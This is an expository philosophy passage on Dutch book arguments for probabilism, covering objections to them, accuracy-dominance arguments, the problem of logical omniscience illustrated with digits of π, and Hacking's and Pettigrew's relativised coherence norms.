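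The usual response is to imagine bets that pay in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so that each extra unit is worth as much to her as the one before. This removes the complications by definition. But no bookie can hand over a unit of utility, so he needs actual goods whose quantity happens to measure utility for this particular agent.

In 2013 Brian Hedden raised a less obvious problem about how to calculate a bet's average gain. The standard calculation weights a win by the agent's credence in *A* and a loss by 1 minus that credence. But we could instead weight the loss by her credence in "not *A*". The two weights are equal if she is coherent, but the argument can't assume she is, because it is supposed to show that she should be.

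Take the agent with credence 0.6 in *A* and 0.6 in "not *A*". If she weights each result by the credence she actually has in it, a ticket on *A* at price *x* has an average net gain of

0.6(1 − *x*) − 0.6*x*,

which is zero when *x* is 0.5. The same calculation gives 50 cents for a ticket on "not *A*". She will pay a dollar for the pair and get a dollar back, so she loses nothing, even though her credences add up to 1.2. The sure loss of 20 cents appears only if we insist that her price for each ticket is 60 cents. Premise 1 therefore already contains, as Vineberg concludes from Hedden's point, a significant part of what the argument was meant to establish.

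### Are bets that are fair singly fair together?

The books for the first two axioms are single bets, so only the argument for additivity needs premise 2 (the package principle), which is not true in general. Vineberg describes someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might stake $2 on either of two bets for the chance to win enough to buy a newspaper, but he won't take both, because then he might have to walk home.

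Bets can also interfere with each other directly. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018) gives the example of an agent who has placed a large bet that she will buy no more bets today. She may then turn down a bet on any sentence, however confident she is that it is true.

Frederic Schick made the general objection in 1986. The argument assumes that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, and Schick saw no reason why an agent has to value them that way. Ann thinks a ticket on rain is worth 50 cents and a ticket on snow 30 cents. If somebody offers her both, she may notice that together they pay a dollar exactly when "rain or snow" is true. She values a ticket on "rain or snow" at 70 cents, so she offers the same for the pair. She can do this even if the bets come one at a time. After buying the ticket on rain for 50 cents, she offers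 only 20 for the one on snow. Ann therefore avoids the 10-cent loss without changing any of her credences.

Setting the stakes in utility is not enough to answer Schick, because we would still have to assume that the utilities of separate bets add up. Premise 2 would follow if Ann valued every bet using one fixed set of weights on the possible worlds, since averages taken with the same weights add up. But anyone whose credences come from such weights is already coherent.

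Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, takes this to be the main remaining objection to the argument. According to Vineberg's summary, he replies that people generally do value bets additively, and that this is good enough for the argument's purposes. He seems to be right about small cash bets, because someone who has just spent 50 cents on a ticket has hardly any reason to value the next ticket differently. An assumption that usually holds would be enough for an illustration, but a proof that every rational agent must obey the third axiom needs more.

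### What is wrong with a sure loss?

Patrick Maher argued in 1993 that Ann need not be irrational even if we grant both premises and her credences commit her to a losing set of bets. If she thinks she will never meet a clever bookie, or would spot the trap in time, the commitment costs her very little. People also have good reasons to accept some sure losses. A small one can be better than the risk of a large one, and a losing bet may bring something else of value, such as the goodwill of the friend who proposed it.

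Alan Hájek showed that incoherent credences also make a sure gain possible. If we reverse Ann's three weather bets, she sells tickets on rain and on snow for 50 and 30 cents and buys a ticket on "rain or snow" for 70. Each bet is still fair at her credences, but now she finishes 10 cents ahead whatever the log records. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book. Every incoherent agent is open to one, but no coherent agent is, because at her credences the average gain from any set of fair bets is zero. So if the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

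Hájek also found a way to repair the argument. The symmetry depends on considering only bets that are exactly fair, but people would also accept bets that favour them. Suppose Ann raises her credence in "rain or snow" to 0.8, which makes her coherent, and a bookie makes her the same three offers. Selling the tickets on rain and snow is still fair, and buying a ticket on "rain or snow" for 70 cents now favours her. She accepts all three and makes the same 10 cents. So once we count favourable bets as acceptable, coherent agents can have sure gains too. They still can't have sure losses, because the converse theorem also holds for favourable bets.

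So there is an asymmetry between coherent and incoherent agents in which bets are acceptable to them, but not in how much money they will make. An incoherent person might only ever meet bookies who offer her the winning side.

#### Forced betting

Some defenders of the argument tried to close this gap by assuming that the agent cannot refuse bets. In a forced betting situation, she must, like de Finetti's banker, take any bet at the prices she posts. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argued in 1976 that incoherence is irrational in such a situation, and that it is also irrational for people who are not forced to bet. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara replied in 1979 that even a forced bettor may be safe, because her opponent might need to know a very complicated logical truth to construct the book. If he is sure to find every winning bet, she should certainly post coherent prices, but those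 prices need not match the credences it is reasonable for her to have.

A prudent betting price can differ from a reasonable degree of belief. Suppose Ann must post a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the quadrillionth digit of π is even, and her opponent knows the digit and can buy or sell as many tickets as he likes. If she posts 50 cents, he can ruin her whether the digit is even or odd. If she posts a dollar, she keeps her money if the digit is even. It would therefore be prudent to post a dollar, but silly to become certain that the digit is even. Forced betting gives us a rule for posting prices, but we need a further argument to turn it into a rule for belief.

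#### Other sure losers

Premise 5 also needs some care, because coherent people can lose for certain too. This can happen through an infinite series of bets, bets placed at different times, or ignorance. Suppose it is already raining and Ann, who hasn't looked outside, has a coherent credence of 0.9 that it is. She will sell a ticket on rain for 90 cents to somebody who has just come in wet, and she will lose 10 cents. A defender of the argument must explain why this is any better than losing 10 cents through incoherence. The natural explanation is that the buyer has information that Ann lacks, whereas a bookie who exploits incoherence needs to know only her credences, so the source of that loss is internal to her.

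But even losses that a bookie can work out from credences alone are not always a sign of irrationality. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. The bookie sells Ann a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and buys an identical ticket from Bob for 40 cents. Together, Ann and Bob lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. J. Ryder pointed out this consequence in 1981, and Pettigrew sets out the argument it suggests, that members of a group should never disagree. Few people would accept that conclusion just because a bookie can profit from disagreement. It is more natural to think that Ann and Bob are doing nothing wrong, but that one person who accepted both prices would be at fault because she would be giving two answers to the same question.

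### The book as a symptom

This suggests another reading of the argument, in which the loss is only a symptom of the fault. Brian Skyrms attributes this reading to Ramsey. On Skyrms's account, the fault is letting one's choices depend on how the options are worded, and the cunning bettor merely exposes it.

Armendt develops the idea by treating the betting story as a drama. Ann's weather book portrays a fault he calls "divided-mind inconsistency", because she values the same payoff at 80 cents when it comes as two tickets and at 70 cents when it comes as one. This violates the principle that a person should not value the same option in two ways at the same time, and he thinks it is hard to find a more basic principle. On this view, the objections that there may be no bookie and that Ann is free to refuse the bets apply to the drama and not to the fault it portrays. Armendt allows that the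 inconsistency may be minor, that the person may not be to blame for it, and that a large enough reward could make it worth having.

Vineberg thinks that not every violation of the axioms involves a divided mind. One of her examples is a person who has the same credence, say 0.5, in every sentence. This person never gives two different values to anything, but she is badly incoherent. Another example is a person whose only mistake is to be less than certain of a single logical truth. Armendt could reply that a ticket that pays a dollar if a logical truth is true is just a dollar under another description, so anyone who prices it at 90 cents is valuing a dollar in two ways. But this reply works only if we count two options as the same whenever they pay the same in every possible world, even if the agent doesn't know that they do.

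Schick's objection returns in the case of additivity. Ann prices two tickets at 50 and 30 cents. She values one thing at both 80 and 70 cents only if the two tickets together are worth 80 cents to her. If she prices the pair at 70 cents, her mind is not divided in Armendt's sense, even though her credences have not changed.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that this reading finds the fault in the agent's preferences rather than in their beliefs. He imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If some of them are more confident of *P* than of "*P* or *Q*", something is surely wrong with their beliefs, although they have no conflicting preferences. Ramsey and de Finetti defined credences in terms of preferences between bets, so they could answer that such agents are impossible.

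Christensen replies that probabilism is interesting only because people can fail to live up to it. A person can be very confident of *P* and yet, through some fault in her thinking, not confident enough of "*P* or *Q*". Since a strong belief can fail to produce another belief that ought to go with it, it can presumably also fail to produce the *preference* that ought to go with it. If so, having the belief and having the preference are different things, and a fault in one isn't automatically a fault in the other.

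### Fairness without betting

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to be willing to bet. They identify an agent's credence with the betting quotient she regards as fair. If her quotients violate the probability axioms, the Dutch book theorem shows that they can't all be fair, so she has committed herself to something impossible. That would make incoherence much like ordinary inconsistency, which is believing several sentences that can't all be true.

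But people can have credences without having any opinion about fair bets. Vineberg points out that a person may lack the concept of a fair bet, or may disagree with Howson and Urbach about how to apply it. Someone who knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but not which, can have credence 1/2 in it while being sure that the fair betting quotient is 0 or 1. Maher argued in 1997 that Howson and Urbach's attempt to explain fairness without mentioning preference or utility also fails.

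Christensen's own version weakens the link between credences and bets further. He suggests that a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet of $200 against $100, meaning that, other things being equal, the credence would justify the agent in judging the bet fair. This doesn't imply that she will or should take the bet, or that she has even thought about it. He then needs two more premises. The first is that if someone can work out in advance, by reasoning alone, how to inflict a sure loss at certain odds, there is something wrong with those odds. The second is that if a single set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

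This version avoids most of the complaints about bookies, although Christensen admits that it is not conclusive. It links credences to odds in the way that expected utility theory prescribes, and that theory presupposes coherence. Christensen replies that people who know nothing about the laws of probability can still see that greater confidence justifies longer odds. That seems right, but this vague sense doesn't single out the exact odds that a Dutch book requires, and Hedden's calculation shows how much depends on them.

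Additivity is again the weak point, because a person's beliefs could sanction two bets separately without sanctioning them together. Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally, so that the prices of bets add up for them. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in a simple agent, and that since the defect lies in the beliefs, the same beliefs are defective in anyone.

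Vineberg rejects the last step. The simple agent's problem is the combination of her credences and her preferences, and the argument doesn't show that the same credences would be at fault in someone who wanted different things. Vineberg still thinks that part of the argument survives. An agent who has incoherent credences and uses them to evaluate bets by expected value will judge a set of bets fair even though it defeats her own aims, and we can discover this without knowing anything about the world or her particular tastes. That is a defect in the way she evaluates her options. It doesn't follow that rationality requires people to connect their beliefs to bets in this way, or that someone who misses a subtle logical truth has been unreasonable.

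### Starting from preferences

Representation theorems support an argument for probabilism that doesn't involve a sure loss. It starts from the premise that a rational agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions. For instance, if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she also prefers *x* to *z*. According to the theorems, if her preferences satisfy these conditions, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility with coherent credences, and essentially only one such description fits. Ramsey's main result is an early example. To reach probabilism, we must also assume that she really has the credences in that description, which Christensen (2001) calls Representation Accuracy in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*.

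It is a large assumption that an agent's credences are the ones that fit her preferences. Lyle Zynda showed that incoherent credences can fit the same preferences if we change the rule for combining them with utilities. For example, suppose an agent's choices fit credences of 0.5 in *A* and 0.5 in "not *A*". Her choices fit credences of 0.25 and 0.25 equally well if we suppose that she takes the square root of each credence before she averages. Christensen adds that beliefs do much more than guide choices. A man's growing confidence that there is a stranger in his house makes him more afraid, and an athlete's lack of confidence can spoil her performance. The credences that best explain all these effects may not be the ones that fit a person's choices perfectly. He suggests claiming the link between preferences and beliefs only for ideally rational agents, since probabilism applies only to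 them, but the link then becomes another norm that needs defending.

### Starting from accuracy

The other route does without preferences between bets altogether. It treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. A common measure of how wrong the estimate is, squared error, is the square of the distance between the two numbers. For an agent with credences in *A* and "not *A*", we add up the two errors:

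| Credences in *A* and "not *A*" | Total error if *A* is true | Total error if *A* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

The agent with 0.6 and 0.6 can see, without knowing whether *A* is true, that she would be more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5. The second pair is said to dominate the first.

The geometry is the same as for the Dutch book, where (0.5, 0.5) was the nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6). If *c* is again the agent's credences, *p* the nearest point of the hull and *s* = *c* − *p*, then *s*·(*w* − *p*) is never positive for any world *w*, and it follows that

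|*w* − *c*|² = |*w* − *p*|² − 2*s*·(*w* − *p*) + |*s*|² ≥ |*w* − *p*|² + |*s*|².

So moving from *c* to *p* reduces her squared error by at least |*s*|² in every world. Her smallest possible loss on the bets with stakes *s* is also |*s*|². In the example, both amounts are 0.02.

De Finetti already had the result for squared error, although he thought of the error as a penalty that the person has to pay. In 1998 the philosopher James M. Joyce turned the idea into an argument about the accuracy of beliefs, and in 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved a theorem that covers many other measures. Pettigrew lists three conditions that a measure must meet:

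- The score for a whole set of credences is the sum of the scores for the individual credences.
- A credence's score changes continuously as the credence changes.
- Someone with a given credence expects it to score better than any other credence would. This condition is called strict propriety.

For any measure that meets these conditions, each incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The last step is the norm that an option is irrational if some alternative is sure to be better and nothing is sure to be better than that alternative.

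Strict propriety is the condition that matters most here. Suppose we measured error by plain distance instead of its square. Someone with credence 0.6 in *A* would expect an error of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. She would expect an error of only 0.4 from being certain of *A*, since certainty would be off by 1 if *A* were false and by 0 if it were true. She should therefore become certain by her own estimate, which seems a good reason to reject the measure. With squared error the figures are 0.24 and 0.4, so she would not expect to do better by becoming certain. But if we did use plain distance, the argument for probabilism would fail. Credences of 0.6 in both *A* and "not *A*" would have a total error of 1 whether or not *A* were true, and so would credences of 0.5 in both. For any credences in *A* and "not *A*", the total errors in the two worlds add up to 2, so no pair can have a lower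 error than another in both.

In arguing for strict propriety, we weighted the error if *A* is false by 1 minus the credence in *A*. Hedden questioned this same step in the betting argument.

A dominated agent would do better with certain coherent credences, but coherence alone doesn't make anyone accurate. Credences of 0.1 in *A* and 0.9 in "not *A*" are coherent, but if *A* is true their total error is 1.62, about three times that of 0.6 and 0.6. Disagreement between people also raises the same difficulty as before. If Ann's credence in rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, their combined error is 0.52 whether or not it rains, and it would fall to 0.50 if both moved to 0.5. If dominance alone were enough to show that one person is irrational, it would seem to show that Ann and Bob are irrational to disagree.

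Like the betting argument, the accuracy argument depends on which worlds we include. In a world where *A* and "not *A*" were both true, credences of 0.6 in each would have a total error of 0.32, compared with 0.50 for credences of 0.5 in each. The second pair dominates the first only because we exclude that world.

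## Why coherence demands knowledge of every logical truth

If we limit the betting and accuracy arguments to worlds where every truth of arithmetic holds, probabilism requires people to know the results of calculations that nobody has done.

Let *D* be the sentence "the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is a 7". Ann knows that the ten digits have turned up about equally often so far (99,800 of the first million decimals are 7s), so her credence in *D* is 0.1 and her fair price for a ticket on *D* is 10 cents. Her net results from a single ticket are:

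| Digit | Ann sells the ticket | Ann buys the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A 7 | −$0.90 | +$0.90 |
| Not a 7 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If this were a bet on the weather, both rows would be possible and Ann would be safe, because each bet wins in one of them. But the digit is the same in every world consistent with Peano arithmetic, so only one row describes those worlds. In all of them, Ann loses 90 cents by selling the ticket if it is the top row, or 10 cents by buying it if it is the bottom row. There is a Dutch book against her either way, but nobody yet knows which bet it is.

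The same is true of any credence in *D* strictly between 0 and 1. To be coherent over the worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic, Ann must have credence 1 in *D* if the digit is a 7 and credence 0 if it isn't. She must also be certain of every other sentence that Peano arithmetic proves, however long the shortest proof is. She can have credences strictly between 0 and 1 only in sentences independent of Peano arithmetic, because these are true in some of the worlds and false in others.

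Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, used almost the same example, the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but his axioms allowed only 0 or 1. He said that most other theories had the same fault. He suggested weakening one axiom, so that two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent. The millionth decimal, first computed in 1973, is a 1, so a bet on 7 would have lost.

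### The same result from the rule about consequences

We can reach this conclusion without any bets. The probability axioms require P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) whenever *A* implies *B*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to a digit of π. If *D* is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies *D*, because no world consistent with arithmetic makes the first sentence true and the second false. So Ann must be at least as sure of *D* as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If *D* is false, then *D* implies "1 + 1 = 3" by the same reasoning, so she must be no more confident of *D* than she is that 1 + 1 = 3.

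The axioms of probability depend only on which combinations of true and false are possible, not on whether one statement is a reason to believe another. This is why "1 + 1 = 2" can imply something about a remote digit of π, even though nobody could use the first as a reason for believing the second.

Ann gains little by treating the axioms of arithmetic as uncertain. If the digit is a 7, her credence in *D* must be at least as high as her credence that the axioms used in its proof are all true. If she is 99% sure that they are all true, she must be at least 99% sure of *D*.

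Requiring only that people take easy logical steps can still require them to know every truth of first-order logic. One easy step is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "*p*" and "if *p*, then *q*" to "*q*". Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), points out that some complete systems of first-order logic have modus ponens as their only rule. Someone who is certain of the axioms of such a system, and whose certainty always carries over from the premises of modus ponens to its conclusion, is certain of every first-order logical truth. The philosopher Ian Hacking had therefore objected in 1967 to requiring even one use of modus ponens. In his view, a person can know *p*, know "if *p*, then *q*" and know that the rule is valid, and still not know *q*, because they haven't thought of putting them together.

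### What makes a loss sure

As Eells puts it, a bookie can exploit incoherence while knowing no more than Ann about matters of fact, provided he is good enough at logic and mathematics. For *D*, he would need to carry out a calculation that would take about a year at the current record pace.

Ann makes a different mistake if she gives credence 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits but 0.6 to "the digit is even". The bookie sells her a ticket on "even" for 60 cents and buys tickets from her on 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for 10 cents each. If the digit is even, she collects a dollar and pays out a dollar. If it is odd, none of the tickets pays. She loses 10 cents either way, and anyone can work this out without knowing any digit of π.

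Both of Ann's losses are sure in the sense that they happen in every world consistent with arithmetic. But as Vineberg explains, "sure" can have several meanings, and what the Dutch book argument supports depends on which one we use.

If a sure loss is one that happens in every possible world, the Dutch book argument supports the strongest version of the second axiom, which requires certainty about all necessary truths. These include "Peano arithmetic is consistent" if the truths of arithmetic are necessary.

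We could instead call a loss sure if there is a proof, from axioms that both parties accept, that the bets lose money. If those are the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the argument supports certainty about all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, including those that nobody has proved, but not about its consistency. If the parties accept only the laws of logic, the argument supports the middle version of the second axiom, which covers logical truths. Anyone who wanted a mechanical test for sure losses would need a still weaker version, which covers only tautologies, because no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

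On a third meaning, a loss is sure if the parties can see it coming. The argument then still counts against Ann's credence of 0.6 in "even", because she knows that the five even digits exclude one another and that the digit is even only if it is one of them. But it does not count against her credence of 0.1 in *D*. Nor does it fully support any of the three versions of the second axiom, since each requires certainty about some truths that the parties may not have recognised. Vineberg adds that we would have to decide whose foresight matters. If the bookie's is enough, Ann's credence in *D* becomes irrational when he finishes his calculation, even if he does it in secret. If Ann's own foresight matters, she can be at fault only for losses she can work out herself.

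This ambiguity damages the argument for probabilism. A sure loss is most plausibly a sign of irrationality when the person could have foreseen it. But the Dutch book theorem yields the full axioms only if "sure" means "in every logically possible world". The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that even an *unforeseeable* loss is a sign of irrationality, and the example of *D* makes that hard to believe.

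### Why a theorem cannot be news

A coherent agent can't learn a theorem by conditionalizing on it. Suppose *E* is a theorem of arithmetic. Her credence in *E* is already 1, so her credence in "*A* and *E*" is the same as her credence in *A*, and

P(*A*|*E*) = P(*A* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*A*) / 1 = P(*A*).

Conditionalizing on *E* therefore leaves all her credences where they were.

Suppose a reliable friend has calculated the quadrillionth digit and tells Ann only that it is odd. Ann should raise her credence in *D* from 0.1 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, just as she would if the digit had come from a lottery machine. A coherent agent can't do this, because her credence in *D* is already 0 or 1, and conditionalizing never changes a credence of 0 or 1.

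In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) describes a student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to find out whether ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p* is a tautology, where "→" means "if … then". She checks the four combinations of truth values one row at a time. The sentence comes out true in each row, and her confidence grows until she has filled in all four and is certain. A coherent student would have been certain before checking any rows, even though this gradual gain in confidence looks like good reasoning.

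Coherence also rules out doubts about whether a proof is correct. Dogramaci (2018) recalls in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error. People who became less confident of the theorem when they heard about the error were responding sensibly to evidence, even though the theorem is a mathematical truth. Philosophers of science face the same difficulty in the problem of old evidence, where a scientist discovers that a new theory implies a fact she already knew.

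Savage remarked in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if doing so cost more than the bet was worth. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

### How hard it is to check for a Dutch book

Suppose Ann wants a procedure that takes a list of credences and reports whether there is a Dutch book against them. Any such procedure could also recognise tautologies. To test a sentence *A*, we give the procedure an imaginary agent who has only one credence, 0 in *A*. If *A* is a tautology, the bookie can get a ticket on *A* from the agent for nothing, and the agent will owe him a dollar in every propositionally consistent world. If *A* is not a tautology, it is false in at least one of those worlds, and there the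 agent loses nothing by buying or selling tickets on *A* at a price of zero. So there is a Dutch book against the agent exactly when *A* is a tautology.

Nobody knows a method of recognising tautologies that always runs in polynomial time. A fast general test for Dutch books would provide one.

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether credences are coherent over the propositionally consistent worlds. In 1988 Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that it is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is a list of worlds and their weights. Coherent credences in *m* sentences lie in the convex hull of the worlds, so they are a weighted average of at most *m* + 1 worlds, and checking the list takes only simple arithmetic. Because the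 problem is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Confirming that credences are *incoherent* is harder, because even someone who already has the losing stakes may need to check them against an enormous number of worlds.

The weakest version of the second axiom is stricter than it looks, because it requires certainty about every tautology of propositional logic, however complicated. Eells observes that some of these tautologies are harder to recognise than simple truths outside propositional logic, such as "anything that is *F* is *F*", which the weakest version does not require anyone to be certain of.

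For arithmetic, unlimited computing time would not remove the obstacle. If the relevant worlds are those consistent with Peano arithmetic, the same imaginary agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when Peano arithmetic proves *A*. No procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether Peano arithmetic proves it. So no procedure can decide, for every list of credences, whether it is coherent, and no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic. A bookie who searches through all possible proofs will eventually find any Dutch book that exists, but a coherent agent may search forever without learning that none exists against her.

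Ann can still settle *D* with a long calculation. But a faster computer won't give her a method for keeping all her beliefs about arithmetic coherent.

### Coherence as an ideal

Many defenders of probabilism accept all of this but reply that coherence is an ideal. A perfectly rational person would be logically omniscient, and the rest of us fall short to varying degrees. Dogramaci distinguishes two ways of understanding this reply.

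The theory might ignore the time that calculation takes, as a physicist ignores friction, in order to make the mathematics easier. But that is no reason to accept an implausible result that comes from ignoring it. Ann is asking how confident to be in *D* before anyone has done the calculation. Her question arises only because calculation takes time, so a theory that ignores that time can't answer it.

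Alternatively, the ideal person might be someone who follows every rule of rationality. Dogramaci attributes this view to Christensen, who defended it in 2004 with a story about Kelly and Cherry. Both know that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, but only Kelly knows that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry has made no mistake, but Kelly has failed to think. Christensen argues that if we remove all failures like Kelly's, we reach logical omniscience in the limit. He also compares rationality to chess, where we can say that ideal play is beyond Garry Kasparov without insulting him.

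Dogramaci replies that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but nobody has to care about most theorems. He borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's principle that people should not clutter their minds with pointless conclusions. On this view, Kelly must draw the conclusion because it matters and follows by a simple step from what she knows. Unlike a chess player, who must move when her turn comes, a thinker can leave most questions unanswered.

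This is a good answer for theorems that nobody cares about. It is less complete for Ann, who may care very much about *D* if she has to bet on it. Each step of the calculation is simple, and anyone who wants the result has a reason to be interested in every step, but Ann is excused because there are far too many of them.

The ideal also gives poor guidance to people who can't reach it. Imagine two people who know none of the digits of π. For each of the first million decimals, one has credence 0.1 that it is a 7 and the other has credence 0. The second person is exactly right about the 900,200 decimals that are not 7s. The first is not exactly right about any. Suppose that a bookie trades one ticket with each of them on every decimal, at their own prices, and chooses whether to buy or sell. This is the most he can win:

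| What the bookie knows | From credence 0.1 | From credence 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Every digit | $179,840 | $99,800 |
| Only that there are 99,800 sevens | $200 | $99,800 |

In the bottom row, the bookie has no reason to treat one decimal differently from another, so he makes the same trade on all of them. He can sell the first person a million tickets for $100,000 and pay back $99,800, or buy a million tickets from the second for nothing. Against a bookie who knows every digit, the person with credence 0 looks like the better reasoner, although she ruled out 7 without any grounds. A bookie with limited knowledge provides a more sensible comparison of the two.

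Vineberg makes the related point that an intermediate credence in a single sentence can fit the evidence better than an extreme one, even if the extreme one turns out to be correct. Dogramaci makes a similar point about the accuracy argument. One of the credences 0 and 1 in *D* must be more accurate than 0.1, but a person who cannot tell which would not become more rational by picking one.

Pettigrew defends a restricted form of the ideal that accounts for Savage's concern about the effort of reasoning. He starts from a theorem, usually credited to Good, that if information is free, a person never expects that getting it before deciding will lead to a worse decision. For an agent with unlimited speed and memory, all logical information is free, so Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient. The agent need not know every fact about the world, because observations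 would still not be free. He thinks the rest of us should work out a logical question only when we expect the answer to be worth the effort.

We can apply this rule to Ann. Suppose she may buy or sell one ticket on *D* for 10 cents. If she doesn't know the digit, she expects to gain nothing from either bet. If she calculates it first, there is a 10% chance that she will buy the ticket and gain 90 cents, and a 90% chance that she will sell it and gain 10 cents. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents to her, which is less than the cost of a year on a server, so she should not calculate it. But to reach this conclusion she had to use her credence of 0.1 in *D*, which coherence forbids.

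## Coherence relative to what the reasoner has not ruled out

The geometry behind the Dutch book theorem works for any set of worlds, even if arithmetic is wrong in some of them. Credences are open to a Dutch book over the set exactly when they lie outside its convex hull. *A note on the Dutch Book method* (Paris, 2001) gives a general proof and uses it to find the counterparts of probabilities for several other logics, including intuitionistic logic, which does not accept every sentence of the form "*A* or not *A*", and paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions. *Nonclassical probability and convex hulls* (2016) describes how Robert Williams built on this work to extend the usual arguments for probabilism to people who reason with such logics.

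If the list of sentences is infinite, we have to test each finite part of it separately, because a Dutch book contains only finitely many bets. The credences that pass every test form the closed convex hull.

Adding a world can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, so coherence relative to a larger set of worlds is a weaker requirement. The agent with credence 0.6 in both *A* and "not *A*" loses in both ordinary worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we add a world (1, 1), where both sentences are true, her credences become a weighted average of the three worlds, with weights of 0.4 on each ordinary world and 0.2 on the new one, so there is no longer a Dutch book against her. An agent with credence 0.4 in both would still be open to a Dutch book unless we also added a world where neither sentence is true.

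### One example, three sets of worlds

Suppose Ann has credences in *A*, in *B* and in "*A* and *B*". There are eight ways to assign true or false to these three sentences, but only four are consistent with the meaning of "and". If Ann then proves that *A* implies *B*, she can also exclude the assignment where *A* is true and *B* is false, which leaves three.

| Worlds admitted | Credences open to no Dutch book | Credence in "*A* and *B*" if P(*A*) = 0.5 and P(*B*) = 0.7 |
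|---|---|---|
| All eight | any three numbers from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| The four that respect "and" | P(*A* and *B*) is at most P(*A*) and at most P(*B*), and at least 0 and P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The three left after the proof | P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) | exactly 0.5 |

With all eight worlds, Ann could be certain of "*A* and *B*" and equally certain that both parts are false.

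A proof can also make acceptable credences unacceptable. Ann may have credence 0.7 in *A* and 0.5 in *B* until she proves that *A* implies *B*. A bookie can then sell her a ticket on *A* for 70 cents and buy one on *B* from her for 50. She loses 20 cents if the sentences are both true or both false, and $1.20 if only *B* is true. She would gain 80 cents if only *A* were true, but her proof rules that out. She has to lower her credence in *A* or raise her credence in *B*, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

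### Which worlds should count?

Pettigrew credits Hacking with seeing, in 1967, how much the argument for probabilism depends on which worlds we include. To show that anyone who breaks the axioms faces a sure loss, we must leave out every inconsistent world. To show that anyone who satisfies them avoids a sure loss, we must include every consistent one.

Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. On this version of the axioms, Ann must be certain only of what she knows to be true, and her credence that one or the other of two sentences is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows that the sentences exclude each other. Hacking also changed the betting argument so that the bookie may know no more than Ann does, about logic as well as about the world. The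 bookie therefore cannot use a secret calculation of the quadrillionth digit of π against her credence of 0.1 in *D*, the sentence that the digit is a 7.

Eells's example of blackjack makes it seem less odd to treat logic and fact alike. The house plays a fixed strategy, so the average return from each way of playing against it is a purely mathematical quantity. This return is too hard to calculate directly, so people have estimated it by having computers play many hands.

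But Eells thinks Hacking's axioms are far too weak. If Ann hasn't noticed that her credences are incoherent, a bookie who knows only what she knows hasn't noticed either, so she passes the test. She gave credence 0.1 to each of the ten digits but 0.6 to "the digit is even". Hacking's rule allows this if she has never considered the five even digits together, although doing so would take her a few seconds.

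Pettigrew defends a version that doesn't mention knowledge. A world is personally possible for Ann if she hasn't yet ruled it out by looking, remembering or reasoning. His norm, Personal Probabilism, requires her credences to lie in the convex hull of these worlds. The accuracy argument also supports this norm because, again, credences lie outside the hull exactly when some alternative is more accurate in every personally possible world.

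Pettigrew uses the worlds a person has not ruled out because he thinks a choice is irrational only if the person can tell from her own limited perspective that another would be better. Calling Ann irrational whenever another option would in fact have turned out better would confuse being rational with being right. He also rejects calling her irrational whenever another option is better in every world that is possible given the real identities of things, because she may be unable to exclude other worlds. For example, the activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so they are the same person in every such world, but someone who has never heard of the change of name cannot exclude a world in which they are two people. Likewise, someone who has not proved that there are infinitely many primes may be unable to exclude a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only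 finitely many primes.

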